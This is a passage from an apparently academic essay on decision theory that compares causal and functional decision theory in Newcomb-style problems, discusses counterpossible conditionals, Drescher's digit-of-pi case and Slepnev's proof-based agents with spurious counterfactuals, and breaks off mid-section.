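CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. The simulated choice helps cause the predictor to put the money in the box, so the argument doesn't need a logical node or any other form of subjunctive dependence. CDT recommends this even if the agent assigns a probability of only 0.1% to being the simulation.

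Andy is in this position if he knows about the experiment, since he and his copy hear the same recording. A causal theorist may therefore also be able to take one box in this case, which is the clearest example in favour of intervening on a logical node.

Neal's argument requires the simulation to be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If simulations had no experiences, an agent who knew that she was conscious could conclude that she was real. Neal would then treat the simulation like a prediction from categories and take both boxes. Some defenders of FDT answer that an agent who acts on this difference no longer chooses as the simulation does, so the simulation would predict her poorly. FDT doesn't require the simulation to be conscious, because an unconscious one can compute the same function.

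The simulated agent must also care about the real one. She will probably cease to exist soon after she chooses, so the money does her no good. If she doesn't care about the real participant, she should decide as if she were real, because if she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since she and the real participant think nearly identical thoughts and she is never sure which of them she is.

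The same condition applies to the twins who must each cooperate or defect. If each cares only about her own winnings, CDT recommends defecting even if she can't tell which of the two she is. It recommends cooperating only if she also cares enough about her twin.

Neal adds a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make. If the real and simulated agents all randomize, they do best if each takes both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, and the plan earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal concludes that we shouldn't think of the real and simulated agents as one person who necessarily makes a single choice. An FDT agent can follow the same plan if her decision function can return an instruction to randomize. All four agents then compute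 the same output, although they may act differently.

The simulation argument works only if the predictor creates somebody the agent might be. Neal doesn't think this restricts the argument much. He argues that a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. Less accurate predictors can rely on categories, and he recommends two-boxing against those predictors. If he is right, CDT gives the correct answer in every case and we don't need subjunctive dependence.

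But we can sometimes learn about the result of a computation without carrying it out. For example, we know that 678 × 987 is even because 678 is even. Similarly, a friend might predict that a philosopher will take both boxes by following her published argument to its conclusion. He wouldn't have to simulate her experience, so there would be no simulated copy that she might be. Neal could say that the friend has put her in the category of people who accept that argument. A defender of FDT could say that the friend followed her reasoning, and would have made a different prediction if it had led to a different conclusion. CDT recommends taking both boxes when such a friend is the predictor, while FDT's recommendation depends on whether following her argument counts as computing her decision function.

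## Supposing that one's own decision function gave a different output

To justify taking one box, Fiona must imagine that her decision function returned "both boxes" and that the prediction changed with it. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if hers returns "one box", it could not have returned anything else. Her claim that the opaque box would probably be empty if her function returned "both boxes" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

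Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that any agent who decides by a fixed procedure faces a similar problem. To compare her options, she has to ask what would follow from outputs that seem possible to her while she deliberates but that her procedure can't produce. A CDT agent can avoid this problem by imagining only that her hand moves differently, which contradicts no theorem. An FDT agent can't avoid it, because she intervenes on the output itself.

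### Why the standard account cannot rank the options

Philosophers usually analyse "would" conditionals with a method that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970. "If A were true, B would be true" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A holds. To judge whether the path would be dry if the gardener had left the sprinkler off, we consider worlds that match ours apart from the sprinkler and its effects, and check whether the path is dry there.

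If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds to check. Lewis counted the conditional as true anyway, because no A-world exists in which B fails. Stalnaker added an "absurd" world in which every sentence is true, with the same result. So if Fiona's function returns "one box", it is true that the opaque box would be empty if the function returned "both boxes", and also true that the box would be full if the function returned "both boxes".

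These truths distort the scores in Yudkowsky's 2009 formula, which multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it and adds the results. Suppose Fiona is certain that her function returns "one box". Every outcome of two-boxing then gets a probability of 100%. The four possible payoffs are $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so two-boxing scores $2,002,000, while one-boxing scores the usual $990,000. If she is instead certain that her function returns "both boxes", one-boxing scores $2,002,000 and two-boxing scores $11,000. In both cases, the act she won't choose gets the higher score.

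Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, reaches the same worry in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) by looking at how mathematicians argue. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In doing so, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. Since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, Fiona would have to accept that if her function returned "both boxes", the opaque box would contain a round square.

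Yudkowsky and Soares instead have their agent, Fiona, change one variable in a graph and follow the arrows, which yields definite figures. They deny that the scenarios she constructs are possible worlds that exist outside her mind, and compare them to notes on scratch paper. But a causal theorist can also get definite figures by following the arrows of a different graph. To say that Fiona's figures are the right guide to action, we need some sense in which the box would have been empty, and would not have been full, if her function had returned "both boxes".

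### Unproved claims and narrow questions

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent may not need a general theory of impossible suppositions. She only has to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output, and people are already fairly good at thinking about how others predict them.

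The mathematicians in this example don't know whether the conjecture is false, so they can explore that case as an open possibility until somebody proves the conjecture. Researchers have designed algorithms that assign sensible probabilities to such claims, for example about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7. But these probabilities measure ignorance, which ends when someone calculates the digit.

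A commenter on the post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a predictor that pays you according to what you *would* have done if the millionth digit of π had been even and you had verified this. If the digit is odd, no correct check could have found it to be even, and the commenter considers the question of what you would have done undefined.

Fiona begins in the mathematicians' position, because she hasn't yet worked out what her function returns. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she soon becomes almost certain that she will take one box. When she then explains why she won't also take the extra $1,000, she relies on a claim about what would have happened if her function had returned "both boxes", even though she now knows that it doesn't. The comparison with unproved conjectures applies to the start of her deliberation but not to this later step.

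Soares and Fallenstein give a better example for FDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that seem to be like this. It seems right to say that this encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and it would still seem right after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP. So people appear to make sense of suppositions they know to be impossible, and to find some of the resulting conditionals better than others.

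How much this supports FDT depends on what we are imagining. We may be picturing someone announcing a fast algorithm and thieves using it to read bank transfers. We can follow those events without deciding what else in mathematics would have to be different. Soares and Fallenstein do not claim to derive a method from the example. They say it isn't clear that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that the questions it would answer are meaningful. Soares, who co-wrote both papers, is more doubtful here than the word "technical" suggests.

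The appeal to narrow questions has a different weakness. The narrow question here is how this predictor's forecast would change if Fiona's function had a different output, and that is the question in dispute. A causal theorist answers that the forecast would not change, because the predictor has already made it. When ordinary people think about how others predict them, they tend to ask what would happen if they were more stubborn or more honest. A person could have been more stubborn without any change in mathematics, so our skill at answering such questions is no evidence that we can reason well about impossible suppositions.

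### Imagining a different function

The obvious way for Fiona to avoid impossible suppositions is to imagine having a *different* function instead of imagining that her own gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant that does this, which they call FDT′. The agent goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do if she used each one, and then takes the action that the best one outputs. Her actual function, *d*, carries out this search and isn't on the list.

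They argue that the variant brings the problem back. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what *d* will return. If the agent imagines using a one-boxing function but leaves the forecast alone, she loses the match between forecast and act. To keep it, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved like the one-boxing function. She then again needs to know what would follow if *d* behaved in a way it can't.

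This is right if the agent imagines changing functions in front of the boxes. But she could imagine having had the other function all along. A competent predictor who examined her would then have found a one-boxing function and forecast one-boxing. This requires supposing nothing impossible about *d*. Schwarz proposes such a supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such agents could exist. They may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why their agent must hold fixed that she follows it.

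A causal theorist will still ask why someone in front of the boxes should care what would have happened if she had always been a different sort of person. But this question belongs to the dispute about which variable to set, and it doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

### Kocurek's two readings of "my decision function"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, Kocurek argues that the problem of counterpossibles arises only under a strong assumption that humans rarely satisfy, and that the problem is solvable even under that assumption, although the best solution remains open. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

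The diagnosis relies on an ambiguity that also occurs outside decision theory. There are eight planets, and although eight could not have been an odd number, the number of planets could have been odd, since one more might have formed. The phrase "the number of planets" can refer rigidly to eight, whatever we suppose, or to however many planets there would be in the imagined situation.

"My decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares read it rigidly, as naming the function Fiona actually has, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. On the non-rigid reading, it refers to whichever function she would have in the imagined situation. She could have had a function that returns "both boxes", so the supposition is contingent.

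On Kocurek's view, the non-rigid reading is arguably enough for the verdicts FDT's defenders want. If Fiona's decision function, whichever function that was, had returned "both boxes", the predictor would very likely have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. In Death in Damascus, Death's book would list whichever city her function chose, so she gains nothing by travelling and should stay where she is. She should smoke in the lesion problem, because her way of deciding doesn't explain why she was born with a lesion.

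The non-rigid reading also suits people better, since most of us don't know which function describes how we decide. Somebody unsure whether she has function *f* or *g* gains little from asking what would follow if *f* returned a different output. The non-rigid reading gives her a calculation that takes her uncertainty into account.

To say when the readings come to the same thing, Kocurek states a condition called Counterfactual Robustness. Let *d* be the function the agent actually has, and let *D* stand for whichever function she has in the situation she is imagining. In slightly simplified notation, with ‖ for "on the supposition that", the condition is

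P(*D* = *d* ‖ *D* returns *a*) = P(*D* = *d* ‖ *d* returns *a*) = 1

Whichever output *a* she supposes her function returned, she remains certain that it would still have been the function she has now. This is a strange thing for most people to be certain of. If you learned that a friend would have turned down a job you expected her to take, you would conclude that she decides differently from how you thought, not that mathematics is different. Kocurek notes that the condition conflicts with the logician Daniel Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

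Kocurek allows some exceptions. A person might learn her own function through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist might become so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The main exception is an artificial agent that can read its own source code. Soares and others at MIRI began developing these theories with such agents in mind, and they often write about what FDT itself recommends, as if the agent knew that FDT was her function. Kocurek says that defenders of FDT have to deal with counterpossibles directly for these agents.

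Certainty about one's code isn't enough to satisfy the condition. We are certain that there are eight planets, but when we suppose that the number of planets is odd, we stop assuming that there are eight. Similarly, a program that has read its own code can ask what would have happened if its programmers had written different code. It has to consider something impossible only if it also holds its code fixed while supposing a different output, and Schwarz questioned that further assumption.

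The twin prisoner's dilemma gives FDT a reason to make that assumption. If Fiona had been given a different function, the predictor who examined her would have forecast a different act. But her twin might well have kept the old function, so on the non-rigid reading Fiona has no reason to expect the twin's choice to change with hers. She could hold fixed that the two of them reason alike, but she would need to justify keeping that fact while giving up others. On the rigid reading, the twin's choice changes with hers because changing what the shared function returns changes it for both of them.

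Kocurek's three test cases don't include the twins. Two of them, Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, involve a prediction, and in both we can suppose that the agent's way of deciding helped to cause that prediction. If so, Spohn's causal account also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The contingent supposition is easy to make when a causal explanation is available, but FDT still seems to need the impossible one when there is none, as with two species on opposite sides of the universe that independently adopt the same decision theory.

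### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

To compare expected payoffs, Fiona needs probabilities that obey the usual axioms, and Schwarz doubts that hers will. While she supposes that her function returned "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could not work out any payoffs. But arithmetic implies that her function returns "one box". She is therefore certain of some premises and also certain that something they imply is false, which no ordinary probability function permits. He adds that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the FDT paper that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise expected utility, but his proof assumes that probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

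In Kocurek's stark version of the problem, we suppose that some claim A is both true and false. Then "A and not-A" has a probability of 100%. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and not-A must each have a probability of 100%. But the axioms of probability also require the probability of not-A to be 100% minus the probability of A, which would make it zero.

Kocurek replies that this argument fails to distinguish the agent's use of "not" from ours. Consider an intuitionist, a logician who rejects the general rule that every claim is either true or false. We might describe her as less than certain of "A or not-A", as *she* uses "not", while we can still be certain that A either is true or isn't, as *we* use it. The axioms are our rules for describing her state of mind, so they govern only our use of "not". Likewise, an agent who supposes a contradiction can give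 her own sentence "A and not-A" a probability of 100%, while we give the corresponding claim in our language a probability of zero. Our description of her then satisfies every axiom.

This shows that an agent can suppose something impossible without breaking the axioms, but it doesn't determine which probabilities she should have. Her distribution can be coherent whether it gives a full box a 1% or a 99% chance when her function returns "both boxes".

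Fiona's small graph is coherent, since the chances of a full box and an empty one still add up to 100% when she sets her function's output to "both boxes". A contradiction appears only if she extends the graph to include the arithmetic that determines what her function returns. She can avoid the contradiction by leaving that arithmetic out, but then her answer depends on what she omits, and she needs a reason to omit the arithmetic while keeping the link to the prediction.

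### Impossible worlds, grounds and new meanings

Kocurek lists several accounts on which some counterpossibles are true and others false. One family of accounts keeps the method of Lewis and Stalnaker but adds impossible worlds. Unlike Stalnaker's absurd world, an impossible world can contain one mathematical error and otherwise be like ours. To evaluate Fiona's conditional, we look for the closest world in which her function returns "both boxes" and check what the opaque box contains there.

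We then have to decide which impossible world is closest. In one, the function's output is different and the predictor foresaw it. In another, the output is different but the predictor's notes and the money are as they are in our world, so the forecast is wrong. Defenders of FDT and causal theorists will repeat an existing disagreement here. A defender of FDT will call the first world closer because it preserves the predictor's reliability, and a causal theorist will call the second closer because it preserves the past.

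Another family of approaches extends causal graphs with variables whose values could not have been different. The arrows from these variables represent *grounding*, in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. For example, "it is cold and wet" is true because it is cold and because it is wet. This approach is close to Yudkowsky's addition of a logical node, and it suits FDT best because the graph directly represents the prediction as changing with the function's output. It still faces the objection that a brain computes a certain function because of how it behaves, rather than the reverse. If that is correct, the arrow between a person's function and her behaviour points the wrong way.

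The account Kocurek favours, developed with Ethan Jerzak, treats an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what words mean. If somebody says "if whales were fish, the largest fish would be a mammal", we briefly use "fish" more broadly to describe the same oceans, and needn't imagine an impossible animal. To test a counterpossible, we look for pairs of a world and an interpretation of the words that make the "if" part true, and check whether the rest is also true under those pairs. Kocurek says that for simple conditionals this yields the same logic as impossible worlds without requiring that such worlds exist, though the two accounts diverge in richer languages. The account may also explain how we can know which counterpossibles are true, since we are used to reasoning with words in unfamiliar senses.

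Only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek concedes that which ones are depends on context, so in a sense the problem remains. Fiona can reinterpret "my function returns 'both boxes'" so that it comes out true, and then either reinterpret the sentences about the prediction to match or leave them unchanged. Changing what her words mean can't move money into or out of a box, so she needs a reason outside the semantics for choosing the matching interpretation.

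All of these accounts answer the objection that FDT's conditionals are trivially true. Each also needs an added measure of closeness, arrow in a graph, or choice of interpretation before it recommends taking only one box.

### How far the change should spread

Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to change everything that depends subjunctively on her function's output and nothing else. It is hard to say what that includes, even for simple addition. A person who adds 6288 and 1048 on paper starts with 8 + 8 = 16, writes down the 6, carries the 1, and ends with 7336. Suppose the sum were 7337. If the change begins in the first column, 8 + 8 is 17, and many other sums change too, including some in the predictor's accounts. If every column stays the same and only the total changes, the total no longer follows from the columns.

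Schwarz raises the same question about decisions. Suppose FDT returns one act in one problem and another in a second, and we imagine a different output in the first. May we hold its output in the second fixed? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing differently in some other problem. Suppose Fiona will face Newcomb's problem twice, with $1,000 in the transparent box today and $1,001 tomorrow. Her function compares expected payoffs, and it is hard to see how such a function could return "both boxes" today and "one box" tomorrow, when the transparent box holds a dollar more. If both outputs change together, two-boxing today also costs her tomorrow's million. If only today's output changes, we are no longer imagining a function that compares expected payoffs.

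A similar question arises about the past. If physics is deterministic, the state of the world long before Fiona's choice, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would take one box. A world where she chose otherwise "must have had different qualities", in Topper's words, and decision theories differ over which ones. Many people find it obvious that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same had they chosen differently, and Schwarz reports that giving up this intuition is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT. A causal intervention keeps those conditions the same by breaking the causal chain at the act.

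FDT's intervention also keeps the past, but it requires more departures. When Andy imagines that his computation returned "both boxes", his copy's circuits must produce that answer in the morning and his own must produce it an hour later, even though the earlier states of both were leading to "one box". Someone who judges closeness by how few physical processes go off course will prefer the causal theorist's scenario, in which only Andy's act does. A defender of FDT can answer that there is only one departure, in what the computation returns, and that both machines correctly output the result. But we can accept that answer only if we already think that the computation explains what the machines do.

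### Drescher's digit of π

Gary Drescher found a case in which TDT lets the supposed change in output spread too far. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher (2010) had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that the first depends on the second if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first, given what we already know.

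In Drescher's example both boxes are transparent. An infallible simulator works out whether the agent would take one box on seeing $1,000,000. A separate module works out whether a certain digit of π is zero, a digit so far along that the agent can only give this a probability of 10%. The predictor puts in the million if either the agent would take one box on seeing it or the digit is zero, but not both. The agent sees that the million is there.

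She can now reason that if she takes one box, the simulator predicted this and the digit is not zero, and that if she takes both, the simulator predicted that and the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her decision. If she strongly wants it to be zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make it so, even though she has no choice about the digits of π.

To show that two-boxing is a mistake, Drescher imagines a long series of agents, each facing a different digit. About a tenth of the digits are zero whatever policy the agents follow. Wei Dai, who developed a theory related to TDT around the same time, adds a $1 billion prize for a zero and works out the payoffs. An agent who sees no million takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

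| What she would do on seeing the million | The digit is zero (10%) | The digit is not zero (90%) | Average, without the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | no million: $1,000 | million: $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | million: $1,001,000 | no million: $1,000 | $101,000 |

The prize adds an average of $100 million to each row, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. Some readers of Drescher's post were not persuaded, because everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes turns out to have a zero. That is true, but the same kind of reasoning led Joe to avoid an academic career. Yudkowsky's definition let mere correlation back into a theory meant to exclude it.

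Yudkowsky agreed that the example was a problem and suggested two possible solutions. One was to build a complete graph of mathematical facts, showing which of them *make* others true. Such a graph would have to leave out some valid implications. Before anyone had proved the Taniyama conjecture, mathematicians knew that it implied Fermat's Last Theorem, and they treated this differently from the equally valid implication from 2 = 1 to the theorem. Drescher asked whether the arrows in such a graph would stand for logical inference or for something else, and what would prevent cycles.

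Yudkowsky preferred the other solution, which treats mathematical facts learned by observing the world differently from those learned by proof. The agent's only evidence that exactly one of the two conditions holds is that she can see the money. So the money should be a physical variable with one arrow from the simulator's output and another from the digit of π. A change in her decision then affects the simulator's output and the money, but does not go back along the other arrow to the digit.

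Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. If a theorem-proving program prints that a conjecture is true, we learn this by looking at a screen, but we would surely still count it as mathematical knowledge. Suppose also that the predictor has simulated the universe and tells the agent, as a theorem about the universe's laws and starting conditions, that the box contains $1,000,000. She can then reach the same conclusion about π by proof, with her eyes shut.

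A reader proposed forbidding the agent to infer one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical one, but a counterexample followed. In it, the agent picks a number from 0 to 2. A hidden calculation has produced a number in the same range, and she gets 1, 10 or 100 depending on whether the two numbers add up to 0, 1 or 2 (subtracting 3 if the total is 3 or more). A screen shows the hidden number minus a perfect prediction of her pick, adding 3 if the result is negative. If she may not use the screen to learn about the hidden number, she can only guess, and will average 37. If she may, she can work out that picking one more than the screen shows (or 0 if it shows 2) always pays 100. The ban therefore lowers her winnings here, even though it protects her in Drescher's case.

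In the same exchange Yudkowsky tried the rule that once a computation has physically finished, the agent should treat everything that follows from it as an ordinary effect and draw the causal arrows accordingly. He illustrated it with a prisoner's dilemma in which a reliable informant tells you that player X will make the same choice as you. X may be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it, and the informant may have simulated you and noticed the match. In that case, cooperating would not change what is on the paper. But if you had instead compared X's code with your own and seen that both must make the same choice, without knowing which, you would have reason to cooperate.

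Yudkowsky said this rule looked somewhat ad hoc. He also granted that the simulator's output is just as constant as the digit of π, and that changing either makes the model equally inconsistent. We feel sure that the agent's decision affects the money and not the digit, but it is hard to find a mathematical difference between them that explains why.

### Where the graph comes from

Drescher's agent and Fiona would both get the right answer if they had the right graph, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no method for learning such a graph from evidence.

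According to Soares and Fallenstein, such a method would have to find the agent's algorithm among the transistors or neurons that carry it out, and recognise the same algorithm elsewhere, even in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Finding perfect copies would not be enough. They imagine an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance. They find it much less clear what to draw for an opponent who uses an imperfect model of the agent, or for an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

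The strength of the arrow between the agent's decision and her opponent's can determine what she should do. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, she gets 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Against an opponent who matches her choice 80% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. At 70%, the two values swap, so defecting is better. If she draws no arrow, defecting is better by 1 whatever she believes about the opponent.

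We can test a causal arrow by experiment. We can only approximate such a test for a logical arrow, by giving the agent different inputs or different code and checking whether the predictor's forecasts change to match. Each trial is informative but runs a different computation, whereas the FDT agent has to evaluate what would happen if the *same* computation gave a different output.

Drescher noticed a related difficulty in Dai's approach, which describes the whole situation as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure. In the usual description, the predictor's simulation and the agent's choice both call the same procedure, and one-boxing comes out best. Drescher wrote a second description in which the predictor's simulation contains a fixed copy that happens to give the same answer. The two programs have the same causal structure and produce the same payout for the agent's actual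 choice. They differ only in what she would have received had she chosen differently, and under the second program two-boxing comes out best. When another participant said that the problem must therefore be underspecified, Drescher replied that the physical facts were complete and that a decision theory should work out what would follow from each choice.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs, or which measures of closeness, earn them the most across a range of typical problems. A designer could use the results, but they wouldn't settle whether an arrow to the predictor is correct, since a causal theorist would also build that arrow into a program whose code a predictor is about to examine.

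## Agents that can prove facts about their own choice

Since nobody knows how to learn a graph with logical arrows from evidence, some researchers have tried to do without one. They treat the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs the agent as one of its parts. If the agent can read the source code of both, it can try to prove mathematically what follows from each of its possible outputs.

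Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) laid the groundwork for agents that prove facts about their own choice, with a proposal that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The most direct consequence of an agent's output is that every program that calls the agent's code receives that output. Dai also recognised what he called logical consequences, which occur when another program contains a differently written routine that always gives the same answer as the agent's code. He left open how the agent would work out these consequences and just gave it a "mathematical intuition" for doing so.

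### Proofs in place of arrows

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev replaced the intuition behind "could" with a search for proofs. His agent searches, up to some maximum proof length, for proofs of statements of the form "if I output *a*, the payoff is *u*", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor executes the agent's code, so the world program runs it twice:

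1. The first run gives the prediction. If it returns "one box", the program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it returns "both boxes", the program leaves that box empty.
2. The second run gives her act, and the program pays her whatever is in the box or boxes she takes.

The agent can easily prove that "one box" leads to $1,000,000 and "both boxes" to $1,000 without examining her own code, because the text of the world program shows that both runs call the same routine. So she takes one box, and nobody has to draw an arrow from her decision to the prediction. If the predictor ran a separately written copy of her code, she could prove that the copy always agrees with her and again take one box. This partly answers Drescher's worry about two programs that describe the same situation, since writing the copy out separately no longer hides the connection.

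These statements use the "if" of ordinary logic, which has the same weakness as Lewis's conditionals about the impossible, because a false "if" part makes the whole statement true. True beliefs of this kind are therefore a poor guide to action. A comment on Slepnev's post describes a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. An agent who believes "if I take act 1, I get 1" and "if I take act 2, I get 5" will take act 2. Both beliefs are then true, the first only because she doesn't take act 1.

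Slepnev's agent acts on what she can prove, which doesn't include every truth. Suppose she could prove that she won't take both boxes, using a proof somewhat shorter than her length limit. She could then also prove that taking both pays a billion, since anything follows from a falsehood. That would be the highest payoff on her list, so she would take both boxes, making her first conclusion false. If her axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, no such proof exists. She therefore can't discover before she chooses that her other options are impossible.

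### The choice between $5 and $10

Nothing in the world program determines what the limit on proof length should be, and if it is too low, the agent will miss the proofs she needs. An agent who instead searches for as long as necessary and settles on the first payoff she proves for each act can fail at a trivial choice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen analyses this failure in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014).

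The agent can take $5 or $10, and the world program pays her the amount she takes. She could prove the correct payoff for each act by reading the program. But she might first prove that taking the $10 pays $0, and then take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true because she doesn't take the $10, and its proof may contain no mistake. A conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false is called a spurious counterfactual.

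Such a proof could come from Löb's theorem. It applies to systems that can express claims about what they can prove, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The theorem is that if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", then it can prove C. Even if everything the system proves is true, it can therefore prove that conditional only for claims it can already prove.

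Let C be "I take the $5". Slightly simplified, Benson-Tilsen's argument runs as follows:

1. From the world program, the agent proves that taking the $5 pays $5.
2. Suppose there is a proof of C. Then there is also a proof that she doesn't take the $10.
3. Anything follows from a false "if" part, so there is a proof that taking the $10 pays $0.
4. Suppose her search reaches this proof before it reaches the proof that taking the $10 pays $10. She then records $0 for that act.
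5. She compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, so C is true.
6. Steps 2 to 5 amount to a proof of "if there is a proof of C, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C.
7. The supposition in step 2 is therefore correct, and she really does take the $5.

Step 4 works only if the agent can prove facts about the order in which she searches. If the step always worked, the same argument would also prove that she takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

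Benson-Tilsen then works out exactly what such an agent does. For each act, she goes down a list of possible payoffs and stops at the first one for which there is a proof. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell her whether any given statement is provable, ensures that she never searches forever. He proves that her choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff at the top of each list. In the choice between $5 and $10, his theorem gives results like these:

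| Top of the list for taking $5 | Top of the list for taking $10 | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $1 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 |

The first row shows the failure just described. In the second row, she makes the right choice for a bad reason, having proved that taking the $5 pays nothing. She proves the correct payoff for both acts only in the third row.

Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) how the first row could come about by accident. Suppose that the world program does a long calculation before it pays the $10. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, so it is longer than the spurious proof, which can ignore it. A programmer who sensibly tells the agent to start with the acts likely to have the shortest proofs may therefore lead the agent to the spurious one.

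### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Slepnev wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that she won't take some act, she takes that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, she finds a provable payoff for each act.
3. She takes the act with the highest payoff.

People who work on these agents call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If there were a proof that she won't take the $10, she would take it, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if her axioms are sound, there is no such proof. There is also no proof that the $10 pays $0, because combined with the proof that it pays $10, it would prove that she doesn't take it. She therefore finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10. The same reasoning shows that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

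The search order in the third row of the table achieves this in another way. If each list starts with a payoff at least as high as any the world could give, a proof that she won't take an act makes that act look as good as possible. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the kind of agent he considers, this is the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff whatever the acts pay.

The repair requires a halting oracle, which no real program can consult, although this matters less if the procedure is meant as a definition of a good choice. Benson-Tilsen is also uneasy that the agent undermines her own self-knowledge, and doesn't know whether the agent would keep the first step if she could edit her code. The repair also doesn't extend easily to agents who use probabilities. An agent who immediately takes any act she considers to have a probability of zero may only raise that probability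 to an infinitesimal.

A less drastic idea is to recognise spurious conditionals by their proofs. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed rejecting "if P then Q" whenever its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. Slepnev replied that someone could recreate the problem by adjusting the formal system to make certain proofs longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tells against a related proposal by Scott Garrabrant. Here act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that it pays 10. Most of us trust arithmetic and would say that act 1 would pay 10. But the agent can prove that it would pay 0:

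- If she took act 1, there would be a proof that it pays 10.
- There would also be a proof that she took it, since one could check this by running her program.
- Together, these would prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a system like this can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
- So arithmetic would be inconsistent, and act 1 would pay 0.

She takes act 2 and gets 5. The proof doesn't refute "I take act 1", and in fact Peano arithmetic cannot refute it. So a conditional can mislead her even when its proof doesn't rely in the usual way on the "if" part being false.

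We could also give every act a small chance of happening by accident, so that none is impossible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent for whom this goes wrong. She is almost certain to choose badly and will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit her. When she considers taking the best act, she infers that the rays would have damaged her, and concludes that she should then pay a large sum to be reset.

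In Newcomb's problem, the accidents would also have to affect the agent and the predictor's copy together, as Slepnev pointed out to a reader who suggested something similar. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes and considers taking one by accident. If the accident affects only her, the copy has still returned "both boxes", so the opaque box is empty and one-boxing pays nothing. She is then imagining the same thing as Bob, the causal theorist, who imagines his hand moving while his reasoning stays the same.

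### Proofs compared with graphs

Slepnev's procedure seems to do what Yudkowsky and Soares had to do by hand. Soares and Fallenstein compare the two approaches using a simple version of the proof-based agent. This agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some act leads to it. If there isn't one, it moves on to the next best outcome, and so on.

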